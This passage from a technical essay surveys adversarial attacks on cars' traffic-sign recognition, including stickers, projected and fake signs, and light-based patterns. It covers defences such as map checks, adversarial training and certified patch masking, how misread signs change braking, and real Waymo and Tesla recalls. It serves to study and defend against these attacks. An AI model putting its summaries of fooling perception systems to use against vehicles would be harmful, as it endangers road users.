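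Road type can settle whether the limit is 30 or 80. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the limit had changed to 80 was 0.5%, but 0.001% might be more sensible if the camera and map both show a narrow residential street. The odds that the camera is right then fall from 5 to 1 in favour to about 100 to 1 against, so the car keeps 30. But this only works if the attacker chooses a limit that is implausible for the road. A false 50 would be plausible on the same street. The 90 km/h limit that the Mobileye unit accepted in town was also plausible if a car considers only the number.

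The behaviour of other traffic offers a similar hint. If a dozen cars pass a supposed stop sign without slowing, the sign is probably false, and a reading of 80 is suspicious where everyone drives at 30. This check doesn't work on an empty road. It also makes correct readings look wrong when congestion keeps traffic well below a high limit or when drivers speed past a low limit at roadworks.

Other cars can share what they read. *MobilBye* proposes checking signs against a database that a navigation app such as Waze could build from drivers' updates. *bAdvertisement* also suggests using other drivers' updates on where signs are and what they show. The EU test even allows a car without a sign-reading camera to pass by using real-time information from other vehicles.

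Checking a sign against other cars' reports helps more when those reports are independent. If a flickering lamp makes one car misread a sign that fifty earlier cars read correctly, their reports expose the error. But a printed pattern stays on the sign for every car that passes. If all the cars use the same recogniser, they may all make the same mistake, and the database will then confirm the false speed limit or even add it to the map. Reports from different makes of car would be better evidence than more reports from one make.

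Maps and shared reports also give an attacker new targets. The car uses its position to find the right map entry, and Khan and colleagues list GPS spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, as one way to attack that position. They also cite research on fabricated sensor data shared between vehicles. *MobilBye* notes that its own database would need an internet connection and would be vulnerable to GPS spoofing. Still, altering a sign and falsifying the car's position at the same time is much harder than just putting a sticker on the sign.

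These checks work only if the manufacturer has built them in, and Wang and colleagues found little evidence in their survey that manufacturers combine the camera with anything else.

### Training the recogniser on attacks

The remaining defences work on the picture alone. The most direct is adversarial training, in which engineers attack their own network while they train it. Where ordinary training lowers the average loss J, adversarial training adjusts the learned numbers θ to lower the loss under the worst pattern δ that an attacker could add:

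min over θ of E[ max over δ of J( f(x + δ), y ) ]

For every training picture, the software searches for a harmful pattern, then trains the network to give the right answer despite it. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The finished network runs as fast as before, which is an advantage in a car.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because engineers can train the network only on attacks they have thought of. Results on signs are modest. After retraining with random shadows, a milder form of adversarial training, the shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues still worked on more than half of the signs. For detectors, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists Meta Adversarial Training, a defence against patches, with a best performance of 47% on a dataset of small traffic lights. A sign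 detector might do better, because signs vary less in appearance, but that figure gives little reason to rely on training alone.

### Covering the patch without knowing where it is

PatchCleanser defends against adversarial patches and provably works for some images. A patch has to influence the network from one place on the sign, so covering that place removes its influence. Because the patch's location is unknown, the software tries covering every place.

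*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a masking defense on a German sign collection. The defense uses 36 overlapping square masks, arranged on a grid so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a chosen size. The software classifies the sign 36 times, each time with one mask in place, and accepts the answer if all 36 agree. If they don't, it takes each answer that differs from the majority and classifies the sign again with a second mask added, trying every possible position. If a differing answer stays the same under every second mask, the software accepts it. Otherwise, it accepts the majority answer.

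This can be proved, for example, for a 30 sign that the network reads correctly under every possible pair of masks when the sign is clean. If an attacker adds a patch that changes the reading to 80, one of the 36 masks will cover the patch. That copy is then the same as a clean sign with a mask on it, so it gives 30 under any second mask. Another copy may give 80 because its mask leaves the patch visible, but one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the answer back to 30. So 80 never stays the same under every second mask, while the 30 from the copy with the patch covered always does. If 80 has no majority, it can't win, and if it has one, the method picks the unchanged 30 instead.

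The 36 masks, applied singly or in pairs, give 36 × 37 ÷ 2 = 666 combinations, and the network has to classify the sign correctly under all of them. This condition is hard to meet for signs because masks over the centre hide the digits or the symbol. On a small network with ordinary training, the four central masks caused error rates of 50% to 59%, compared with about 3% for masks near the border. None of the 651 speed limit pictures in the test met the condition.

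Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the network on signs overlaid with pairs of these masks, with extra training on the centre. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that their larger network, ResNet-50, classified correctly. Certified pictures are those for which the proof holds.

| Training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
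|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The defence made a normally trained network slightly worse at recognising patched signs. It helped when the network was trained with masks, but the defended network then misclassified 6.3% of clean signs, compared with 0.8% for an undefended, normally trained network. A car maker would probably find that hard to accept, since almost every sign on the road is clean.

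The 85.7% figure may overstate accuracy against an informed attacker, because Saxena and colleagues computed their patches against the undefended network. Somebody who knows about the masks could design a patch to survive them as often as possible. But the proof shows that no patch of the permitted size can reduce accuracy on these test pictures below 60.0%, whatever the attacker knows. This guaranteed minimum is the main attraction of a certified defence, since most other defences have none.

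The permitted sticker is a single square covering 2.4% of the picture, or about 12 cm wide if a 75 cm sign fills the picture. The proof doesn't cover two stickers on opposite sides of the sign, a ring around its border, a shadow or a full-size poster, and most of the attacks that researchers have tried on the road are of those kinds. It also can't be used on the road to identify which of the car's readings are safe, because the check requires the correct label. Training can't recover a digit that the masks cover completely. If they hide the "3" of a 30, the rest could equally be part of an 80. Saxena and colleagues don't break down the 60.0% by type of sign, so the share for speed limits may well be lower.

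Checking signs this way also takes time. At 20 pictures a second, even an undisputed sign requires 720 classifications a second, and a disputed one could require up to 13,320. A car could reduce this number by checking only a few pictures of each sign. This test used only digital patches.

PatchCleanser also needs a picture already cropped to the sign, so it can't help if a hiding attack keeps the detector from finding one. DetectorGuard, which is designed for that case, uses a robust classifier to look for evidence of objects across the whole picture and checks whether the ordinary detector has detected them. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, it provably resists patch hiding attacks on the objects it can certify and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by less than 1%. The tests used general and driving image collections, not signs in particular. ObjectSeeker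 (2023) also protects detectors against hiding attacks. It blanks out large parts of the picture in turn, runs the detector on what is left each time and merges the results. But a sign is tiny in a large street scene and easily disappears with the blanked part.

### Finding and removing the patch

Most other defences try to find the patch and erase it. Some smooth out areas where neighbouring pixels differ unusually sharply. Others train a second network to recognise patches, or use an image-generating model to find parts of the picture that don't look like an ordinary scene.

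*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences under the same conditions, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. The patches targeted the detection of people, not signs. Without a defence, they reduced the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed people and false reports, to 30.7. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 76.5 and was among the fastest. A defence called PAD reached 76.1 but took around 30 seconds per picture, long enough for a car at 25 mph to travel over 300 metres.

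These gains are large, but Zheng and colleagues also found that attackers who design a patch with the defence in mind can substantially bypass existing methods. Defences with complex or randomised models resisted these attacks relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share. Patches that look like natural pictures were harder to remove because they differed from the examples used to train the defences. Fakes like DiffSign's, which resemble street art, would pose the same problem.

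Two further findings suggest that signs would be harder to protect. In the printed tests, scores with a defence were 30% to 50% lower when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on. A sign 3 metres to the side of the car's path stays within that range until the car is about 5 metres away. Erasing a patch from a shirt also leaves the wearer's head, arms and legs visible, while erasing one from a speed limit sign may remove a digit.

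Detecting projected signs requires different evidence. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, who showed projected images to a Tesla and a Mobileye unit, proposed small neural networks that separately check the light, surface, depth and surroundings of a suspected sign. For example, leaves show through a stop sign projected onto a hedge. This method needs only the camera, but a printed fake on a flat board would look normal in most of these respects. *MobilBye* suggests making real signs three-dimensional so that a flat projection couldn't imitate them, which would mean replacing existing signs.

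### More frames and more cameras

A car can also compare its readings over time, for example by accepting a sign only after five matching frames in a row. At 20 frames a second, this takes a quarter of a second, during which a car at 25 mph travels 2.8 metres. If a fake fools the recogniser in half of all frames at random, the chance that it does so in any particular five in a row is 3%. But the car takes about 50 frames over the last 30 metres, so the chance of at least one such run of five is about 55%. The rule would do almost nothing against DiffSign's fake 5 km/h sign, which fooled the research detectors in 97.7% of frames in sunshine.

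The same rule, however, makes it easier to hide a real sign. If a pattern hides the sign in half of the frames, a car that needs five detections in a row would miss it on about 45% of approaches, whereas a car that accepts a single detection would almost always notice it.

Several forward cameras help more against attacks that use light than against printed patterns. If one camera has an infrared filter and the other doesn't, an infrared lamp will change only one picture, and two cameras with different exposure times would record different stripes from a flickering lamp. A sticker appears in both pictures, but a camera with a longer lens may still help. With twice the focal length, a sign 30 to 40 metres away appears as large as it does at 15 to 20 metres in the ordinary camera. In the measurements by Wang and colleagues, the FTE pattern hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres,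 so a car with the longer lens would probably detect the sign much earlier. This is an inference from tests with a single camera. An attacker could also compute a pattern for both lenses, though the earlier attacks had trouble covering even the distances that one lens sees.

### What memory does to a defence

Because a car with spatial memorisation stores a sign, real or fake, after one brief detection, a defence has to meet very different standards against hiding and appearing attacks. Assume five separate chances to store a sign during an approach, and an attack that would succeed every time without a defence. Let r be the probability that the defence corrects the camera at each chance. Then

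hiding attack succeeds: (1 − r)⁵

appearing attack succeeds: 1 − r⁵

To keep either attack from succeeding on more than 5% of approaches, the defence has to work on 45% of its chances against the hiding attack and 99% against the appearing attack. A defence that works on 90% of its chances would stop practically every hiding attack but still let the fake sign through on 41% of approaches.

Wang and colleagues predicted this difference but left tests of it to later work. The figures again assume that the chances are independent. The car also has to detect a stop sign early enough to brake. In an earlier simulation by Wang and colleagues, the car was always tracking the stop sign before it reached its minimum braking distance, even under attack. A defence against stronger patterns would need to restore this early detection.

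Engineers could let the car delete a stored sign if later pictures contradict it. That would make fakes that work only at long range less effective, but the car might also delete a real sign when an attacker's pattern takes effect close up or a lorry blocks the camera's view of it.

A map check has an advantage here because its result doesn't vary from one picture to the next. If the map has no stop sign at this spot, a car that follows the map rejects the fake at all five chances. Map checks are therefore well suited to countering the attack that image filters handle worst, except at roadworks and other places where a new sign may be real.

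## How a misread sign changes braking and speed

If the car's checks don't catch a misread sign, the harm depends on the sign, the car's speed and what the other sensors can still detect. Missing a stop sign at an open, empty junction may cause no harm, but a car that reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 can hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for, even if its LiDAR and radar work perfectly.

### What the planner does with each sign

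At a stop sign, a typical planner plans a speed that falls to zero at the line and lets the car continue once the junction is clear. At a yield sign, it compares the car's arrival time with that of each vehicle on the other road and slows the car only if the times conflict. A no entry sign rules out a road, and a speed limit caps the car's speed until the next limit.

| Sign | Missed | Invented | Altered |
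|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The car enters the junction without stopping | The car stops where nobody expects it to | Read as a speed limit: no stop, and perhaps a new cruising speed |
| Yield | The car takes priority it doesn't have | The car waits for traffic that should wait for it | Read as "priority road": the car doesn't give way |
| No entry | The car may drive against the traffic | The car avoids a legal road or gets stuck | Read as a speed limit: the ban disappears |
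| Speed limit | The previous limit stays in force | The car slows down or speeds up | The car drives at the wrong speed |

Researchers have mostly tested stop signs in simulated driving, so the rows for yield and no entry signs are inferences from how planners generally work. They also don't apply to a car that plans with a vision-language model, which may follow the words on a placard.

Some of these errors are harder to cause than others. Zimmer and colleagues used infrared attacks to try to make a classifier read speed limits as the lowest limit, so that a car would brake, or as the highest, so that it would accelerate. They also tried to make it read a stop sign as a speed limit, which was the hardest change, probably because the two signs look so different. In flickering-light tests by Guo and colleagues, the attacks worked less well on yield signs than on stop and speed limit signs,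 probably because yield signs are inverted triangles. Changing one speed limit into another is therefore one of the easier errors to cause, and the car's other sensors do little to correct it.

### What the other sensors can still prevent

A car that misses a stop sign can still detect crossing traffic with its cameras, LiDAR and radar. Whether it can avoid a collision depends on how early it detects the other vehicle. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 22 metres to stop if it takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard but possible on a dry road. If it detects the crossing vehicle from 30 metres before the junction, it can stop in time. If a building blocks the view until the last 10 metres, the car enters the junction at over 26 mph. Road authorities often put stop signs at junctions with poor views, where the car most needs the sign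 because its sensors are likely to detect crossing traffic late.

If the car misses a yield sign, its planner may predict that a vehicle with the right of way will yield, and so start braking only when that vehicle doesn't. The sensors still measure the other vehicle's position and speed, but these don't establish who has the right of way.

Sensors also help only late when a car misses a no-entry sign. If the car drives the wrong way at 50 km/h towards traffic travelling at 100 km/h, the gap closes by about 42 metres every second. A sensor that detects an oncoming vehicle at 150 metres gives both vehicles 3.6 seconds to avoid a collision. A map that stores the direction of each lane offers better protection, because the planner would not choose that road. The exception is when roadworks have temporarily reversed the traffic.

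### Why older attacks did not make a car run the stop sign

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² ÷ 2a

to stop. If it detects a stop sign before it is this close to the line, it can still obey the sign, whatever the recogniser missed earlier. The table gives the distance for hard braking and for a gentler rate.

| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² |
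|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

In 2023, Wang and colleagues published the main study of how hiding attacks affect a complete driving system. They used the detection rates from their outdoor videos of printed stop signs in SVL, a driving simulator. The simulator supplied the correct detection of the stop sign in each frame, and the software discarded detections at random to match the measured rates. For example, if a pattern had hidden the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the software discarded about 60% of the detections at that distance.

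The remaining detections went to a tracker, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and to controllers that steered and braked the simulated car. The researchers counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line. They tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, which are common on American roads with stop signs, and ran each test ten times from different starting positions.

The five tested combinations of attack and detector had hidden the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but none caused a violation at any speed where the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign.

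The SIB attack on YOLO v3 shows why. It hid the sign in 53.1% of frames overall, but most of these misses happened far from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres away, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. At 30 mph the car needs 15 metres to stop, so it was already tracking the sign before it had to brake. A few scattered misses after that don't remove the sign from the tracker. If the tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row, the probability that it deletes the sign at any given moment is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

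RP2 on YOLO v2 had the highest success rate, 71.2%, but it is a weaker example because most of its apparent success came from distances at which YOLO v2 also missed clean signs. Over the range of distances that affects braking, RP2 hid the sign in only 33.1% of frames. The study's later comparison includes this detector only at 25 mph, the only speed at which the car always stopped for a clean sign.

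Ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. But the result is more convincing because it was the same for several attacks, detectors and speeds.

### The redesigned attack

Wang and colleagues then used the two changes described earlier to redesign the patterns to work at the distances that affect braking. The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the stop line. The older versions caused no violations in any of these six conditions.

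| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 100% | Not included | Not included |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | Not included |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

On average, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Matching the practice images to the sizes a camera records raised it by only 20 points on its own, and limiting the search to the relevant distances raised it by 28. The 10% figure depended on an extra smoothness term. Without that term, the attack on YOLO v5 failed in every run at 25 mph.

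The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the sign is small and easier to hide. For example, a car at 35 mph has to start braking 20 metres from the sign, before YOLO v5 can easily detect it, while a car at 25 mph can wait until 10 metres.

A violation can range from a slight overshoot to driving through without braking. If the car at 35 mph detects the sign 15 metres from the line and immediately brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it crosses the line at about 18 mph and stops 5 metres beyond it. That could put it in the path of crossing traffic, but it is less dangerous than crossing at full speed. The car might also drive on if its planner calculates that it is too late to stop.

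Dropping detections at random is a questionable simplification. On a real approach, neighbouring frames look almost the same, so misses probably come in runs. Long runs of misses would help the attacker by making the tracker delete the sign. But detections would also come in runs, and many trackers need only three or four in a row to accept an object. It is therefore unclear whether the simulation makes the attack look stronger or weaker than it would be on a road.

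The simulated tracker's short memory probably had little effect on the results at 35 mph. The tracker dropped a sign after a set number of missed frames, and the longest setting tested was 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. Three of the four production cars in the later test remembered signs until they had passed them. But a tracker can only retain a sign the car has detected, and the redesigned pattern kept YOLO v5 from detecting the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres. The redesigned attack also still caused violations with the 40-frame setting. Memory would probably matter more at 25 mph, where the pattern that caused a violation in 10% of runs left the sign detectable in about three quarters of frames between 15 and 25 metres.

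Gentler braking helps the attacker. At 35 mph, even the original FTE pattern caused violations when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, in 20% of runs with one set of tracker settings and 50% with another, but it caused none at 6 metres per second squared. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, though. A car braking at the gentler rate needs 36 metres to stop from 35 mph, and YOLO v5 found even a clean sign in only 25.3% of frames between 35 and 40 metres. The published comparison has no clean sign at that braking rate, so it doesn't show how many of the violations the attack caused.

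The redesigned attack also requires full knowledge of the detector, and the simulated car had no map to check signs against. Wang and colleagues say the attack's effect on a real automated car is still unclear.

In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result. They edited the stop sign in CARLA, another driving simulator, to resemble patterns from earlier papers. The car approached at 85 km/h (53 mph) and applied constant braking once it detected the sign with enough confidence. It stopped about 4 metres before a clean sign but about 10 metres past an altered one.

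Speed explains much of the difference between the two studies. At 85 km/h, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 46 metres to stop, more than twice the distance at 35 mph, so even a short delay in detection matters. The fixed braking force also contributes to the difference. When Romano Martinez and colleagues let the car calculate the braking it needed from its speed and distance to the sign, it stopped 7 metres before the altered sign. Whether a pattern causes a violation can therefore depend on how the car brakes, even if the sign is detected at the same moment.

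### What a wrong speed limit does to braking

Misreading a speed limit changes the distance the car needs to stop for every later hazard. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres from 30 km/h and about 41 metres from 80 km/h. The distance grows because the car's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed, and is about seven times as large at 80 km/h.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead and the car takes half a second to respond. At 30 km/h, it travels 4 metres before braking and stops after 10 metres in total. At 80 km/h, it travels 11 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 71 km/h. LiDAR and radar may detect the person just as early in both cases, but the faster car has too little room to stop.

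A car takes time to reach the new speed. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, going from 30 to 80 km/h takes about 7 seconds and 106 metres. On a short street, it may never reach 80, because planners also limit speed for bends and slower cars ahead. The error is more dangerous on a long, straight road through a village, where nothing else slows the car down.

The effect also depends on the function that uses the limit. A speed limiter that reads 30 as 80 no longer holds the car to 30, but the driver still has to press the accelerator. Cruise control that adopts the limit accelerates the car by itself. Guo and colleagues note that newer readings may overwrite earlier ones, so in either case a correctly read repeater sign would limit the time the car spends at the wrong speed.

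### McAfee's altered 35 mph sign

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports the best-known test in which a production car changed its speed. The researchers used a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which both read signs with a Mobileye camera. Four computer-generated stickers on a 35 mph speed limit sign made the car read the limit as 85. The researchers then removed stickers one at a time and found that a single strip of black electrical tape, about 5 cm long, was enough to cause the same misreading. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3, so the digit looked more like an 8.

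The final version hardly counts as an adversarial patch, since making it required no access to a neural network. It worked because 3 and 8 look alike and the software accepted 85 mph as a plausible limit on that road. Many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

In the driving test, the car passed the sign and its cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph, but the driver braked well before the car reached that speed. The car adopted the false limit only when the driver double-tapped the cruise control lever, and apparently only with the first version of this function. McAfee reports that the function then engaged every time the car misread the sign.

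If a car did speed up from 35 to 85 mph, its braking distance would grow from about 20 to 120 metres. At 2 metres per second squared, the acceleration would take 11 seconds, easily long enough for an attentive driver to notice. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that McAfee did not consider the issue a serious risk to motorists.

Tesla had stopped using Mobileye cameras in 2016, before McAfee published the weakness, and Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its cameras dealt with the problem. A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee describes this test as very limited. Neither company announced plans to fix the older cars.

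At the time, the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs. That has changed, and a Model 3 driver now taps to adopt the displayed limit, much as drivers used the double tap in 2020. The driver can reject an absurd limit, but only by looking at the number before tapping. The McAfee test is therefore weak evidence about whether a current Tesla would misread the tape, but a misread limit can still become the cruise control's set speed.

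### Needless braking and the cars behind

Fake signs create a different danger because they can make a car stop where no real sign requires it. Ma and colleagues placed their DiffSign fake stop sign in a CARLA simulation, and the car stopped for it in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older SIB fake or for the pictures generated without a detector. In outdoor tests, a detector recognised the DiffSign fake from up to 30 metres away, but the SIB fake only from about 15 metres, even though the SIB fake had been computed for that detector.

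Fifteen metres is also roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 30 mph. If the car is closer than that when it recognises a fake stop sign, it may be too late for the sign to affect its plan. A single brief detection is enough to put a fake sign on the dashboard, but it is enough to stop the car only if it happens early. A fake speed limit sign can still work when recognised late, because the car can slow down after passing it.

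When a car brakes for a fake stop sign, the car behind faces the greater risk. Suppose two cars drive at 80 km/h with a one-second gap, or 22 metres. The first brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second driver would need a gap of 33 metres to avoid a collision. With 22 metres, the cars collide at a speed difference of 9 metres per second, or 32 km/h. Drivers who watch for brake lights at a junction have no reason to expect a stop on an open road.

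When a car brakes, the driver immediately behind may avoid a collision while someone farther back does not. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) describes how reaction delays add up when each driver responds only to the car directly ahead. If each delay is 1.5 seconds, the fifth driver behind starts braking 7.5 seconds after the first car. In practice, many drivers can see past the next car and react sooner.

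Even without a collision, one car's braking can disturb dense traffic long after that car has driven away. *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, a 2008 chapter on traffic modelling, explains that each driver has to slow down slightly more than the one ahead to regain a safe distance, until cars farther back come to a stop. The resulting stop-and-go wave moves backwards through the traffic at about 15 km/h and can travel more than 10 km. At that speed, it takes about 40 minutes to cover 10 km. On a quiet road, the gaps between cars absorb the disturbance.

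Nobody seems to have measured this effect for a sign attack. *bAdvertisement* suggests that a false speed limit hidden in an advertisement on a bus could slow a group of cars and cause congestion. In its tests, a Mobileye 630 PRO read numbers in lottery advertisements on the back of a car as limits of 30 and 50 km/h. But this add-on unit only warns the driver, so the tests did not show that the false readings would slow traffic.

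Li and colleagues found the same gap in research on sensor attacks generally, which focuses on the attacked car and neglects the traffic behind it. They propose scenarios for simulating the wider effects, but these involve false data about the distance and speed of the car ahead, not false signs, and have not yet produced results.

Complaints about Teslas give some idea of what needless braking looks like in practice, although nobody has linked them to signs. Complaints to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022. Drivers typically described suddenly losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed. According to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, the slowing lasted one to three seconds and the regulator identified no collisions. Reports fell from 45 in 2024 to three in the first part of 2026.

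A loss of 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared, a little over half the rate in the collision example. The absence of identified collisions suggests that following drivers can usually cope with short braking of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they could cope with a fake stop sign, which would bring the car to a complete halt.

### With a driver and without one

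A supervising driver can correct some of these errors much more easily than others. If a car starts to accelerate towards 85 mph, the driver has several seconds to look at the speed and brake. A missed stop sign leaves far less time, because the only warning is that the car fails to slow down. From 30 mph, a comfortable stop at 2 metres per second squared begins 45 metres before the line. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard has to notice the problem at least 35 metres before the line. The car covers the 10 metres between those points in about 0.7 seconds, so a driver who waits to see whether it will brake is likely to cross the line.

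The driver may see the sign and brake without waiting for the car. Romano Martinez and colleagues argue that drivers can often notice stickers or odd lighting on a sign and take over. A driver who can read "STOP" doesn't need to notice the tampering, only that the car isn't obeying the sign. Drivers are less protected when the alteration also fools people, as the strip of tape did.

A car gives no warning when it misreads a sign, because the recogniser reports the wrong reading with the same apparent confidence as a correct one. Li and colleagues point out that false data trigger no warning either, whereas a jammed sensor stops delivering data, so the car can warn the driver to take over. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that cars should announce their reasons. A message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating"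 would show a passenger or backup driver what had gone wrong and give them a chance to intervene. This would help with invented and altered signs. If the car misses a sign, it has nothing to announce, although it could show that it plans to cross a junction without stopping.

The accelerator can't cancel a stop in Tesla's stop sign function. Even an attentive driver who recognises a fake sign therefore has to know another way to switch the function off, and do it before the car behind gets too close.

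In a driverless car, nobody is there to judge whether a sign makes sense. Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, tested Waymo's robotaxis by standing near a road in a T-shirt with a stop sign on it. The robotaxis stopped for him, and CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that they drove on when he hid the shirt or walked away. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists the experiment among AI incidents.

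Some viewers objected that the cars had stopped for a pedestrian, so Carr repeated the test from the pavement, and a car stopped again. At night the cars stopped only some of the time, possibly because the shirt reflects less light than a real sign, Carscoops suggests. Carr believes the cars may have classified him as a construction worker holding up a stop sign. The tests were informal, with no published count of attempts, but the cars' reaction when the shirt was hidden makes the pedestrian explanation less likely.

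If Carr is right, the cars' behaviour was reasonable. Construction workers hold up stop signs that no map contains, and driving past one could kill somebody. A human driver would have looked at the T-shirt and carried on, but the robotaxi waited until the sign disappeared. The same caution lets anybody with a printed shirt hold up a robotaxi and the traffic behind it. It doesn't protect against a hidden sign, and driverless cars have also failed to obey real, unaltered signs.

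## Failures to obey signs on public roads

American regulators have investigated several groups of cars that disobeyed real signs and signals, with no evidence of an attacker. These cases show what happens in traffic when a car disobeys a sign. They are weaker evidence about sign recognition, because a car can read a stop sign correctly and still drive past it, and the published files often don't show whether the car misread the sign.

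| Case | Vehicles | Events counted | Injuries | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla recall, February 2023 | 362,758 | 18 warranty claims, possibly related | None known | Software update |
| Tesla investigation, opened October 2025 | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires | 23 | None announced when it opened |
| Waymo school bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | None | Software update, November 2025 |
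| Waymo school bus query, opened November 2026 | 2,895 | Total withheld | None reported | Under review |
| Waymo closed-lane recall, November 2026 | 4,488 | Several, no collisions | None | Still in development on 20 November |
| Tesla robotaxi petition, October 2026 | About 1,000 | 4 reports, no crashes | None | Under review |

### Stop signs that fold out of a bus

An American school bus carries a stop sign on a hinged arm that swings out while children get on or off. Red lights flash at the same time, and other traffic generally has to wait. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, counts bus-mounted signs as traffic control devices, like those at the roadside. Because these signs appear wherever a bus stops, they can't be stored in a map, and a car has to detect them as it drives.

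The first investigation began with a single media report, which NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) summarises. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

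In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes failed to wait for school buses. The company had designed them to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The car had already recognised that it should wait, but the rule against blocking priority vehicles overrode this, so a better sign recogniser would probably not have helped.

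Waymo changed the order of priority and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. It noted that the sensors and software for avoiding people and vehicles kept working while the cars passed the buses. That may help explain why nobody was hurt, though luck may also have contributed.

The recall's 12 citations cover only this fault. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Wessling's *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (2025) reports that five of the Austin cases came after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars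 may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet.

That can't explain an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

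This failure differs from the one in the recall. The car was apparently unsure what the bus's signals meant, which is a recognition problem, and the remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Remote assistance could also protect against a tampered sign, but only if the car asks for help and the person answers correctly.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has fixed the defect. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA has not published the total. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, reports that the regulator marked the total confidential. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

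### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's robotaxis have also driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, which led the company to recall their software in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In the recall file published by NHTSA (2026), Waymo attributes at least some of this behaviour to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". It is therefore unclear whether the cars recognized the construction zones.

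The problem recurred in the autumn. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet.

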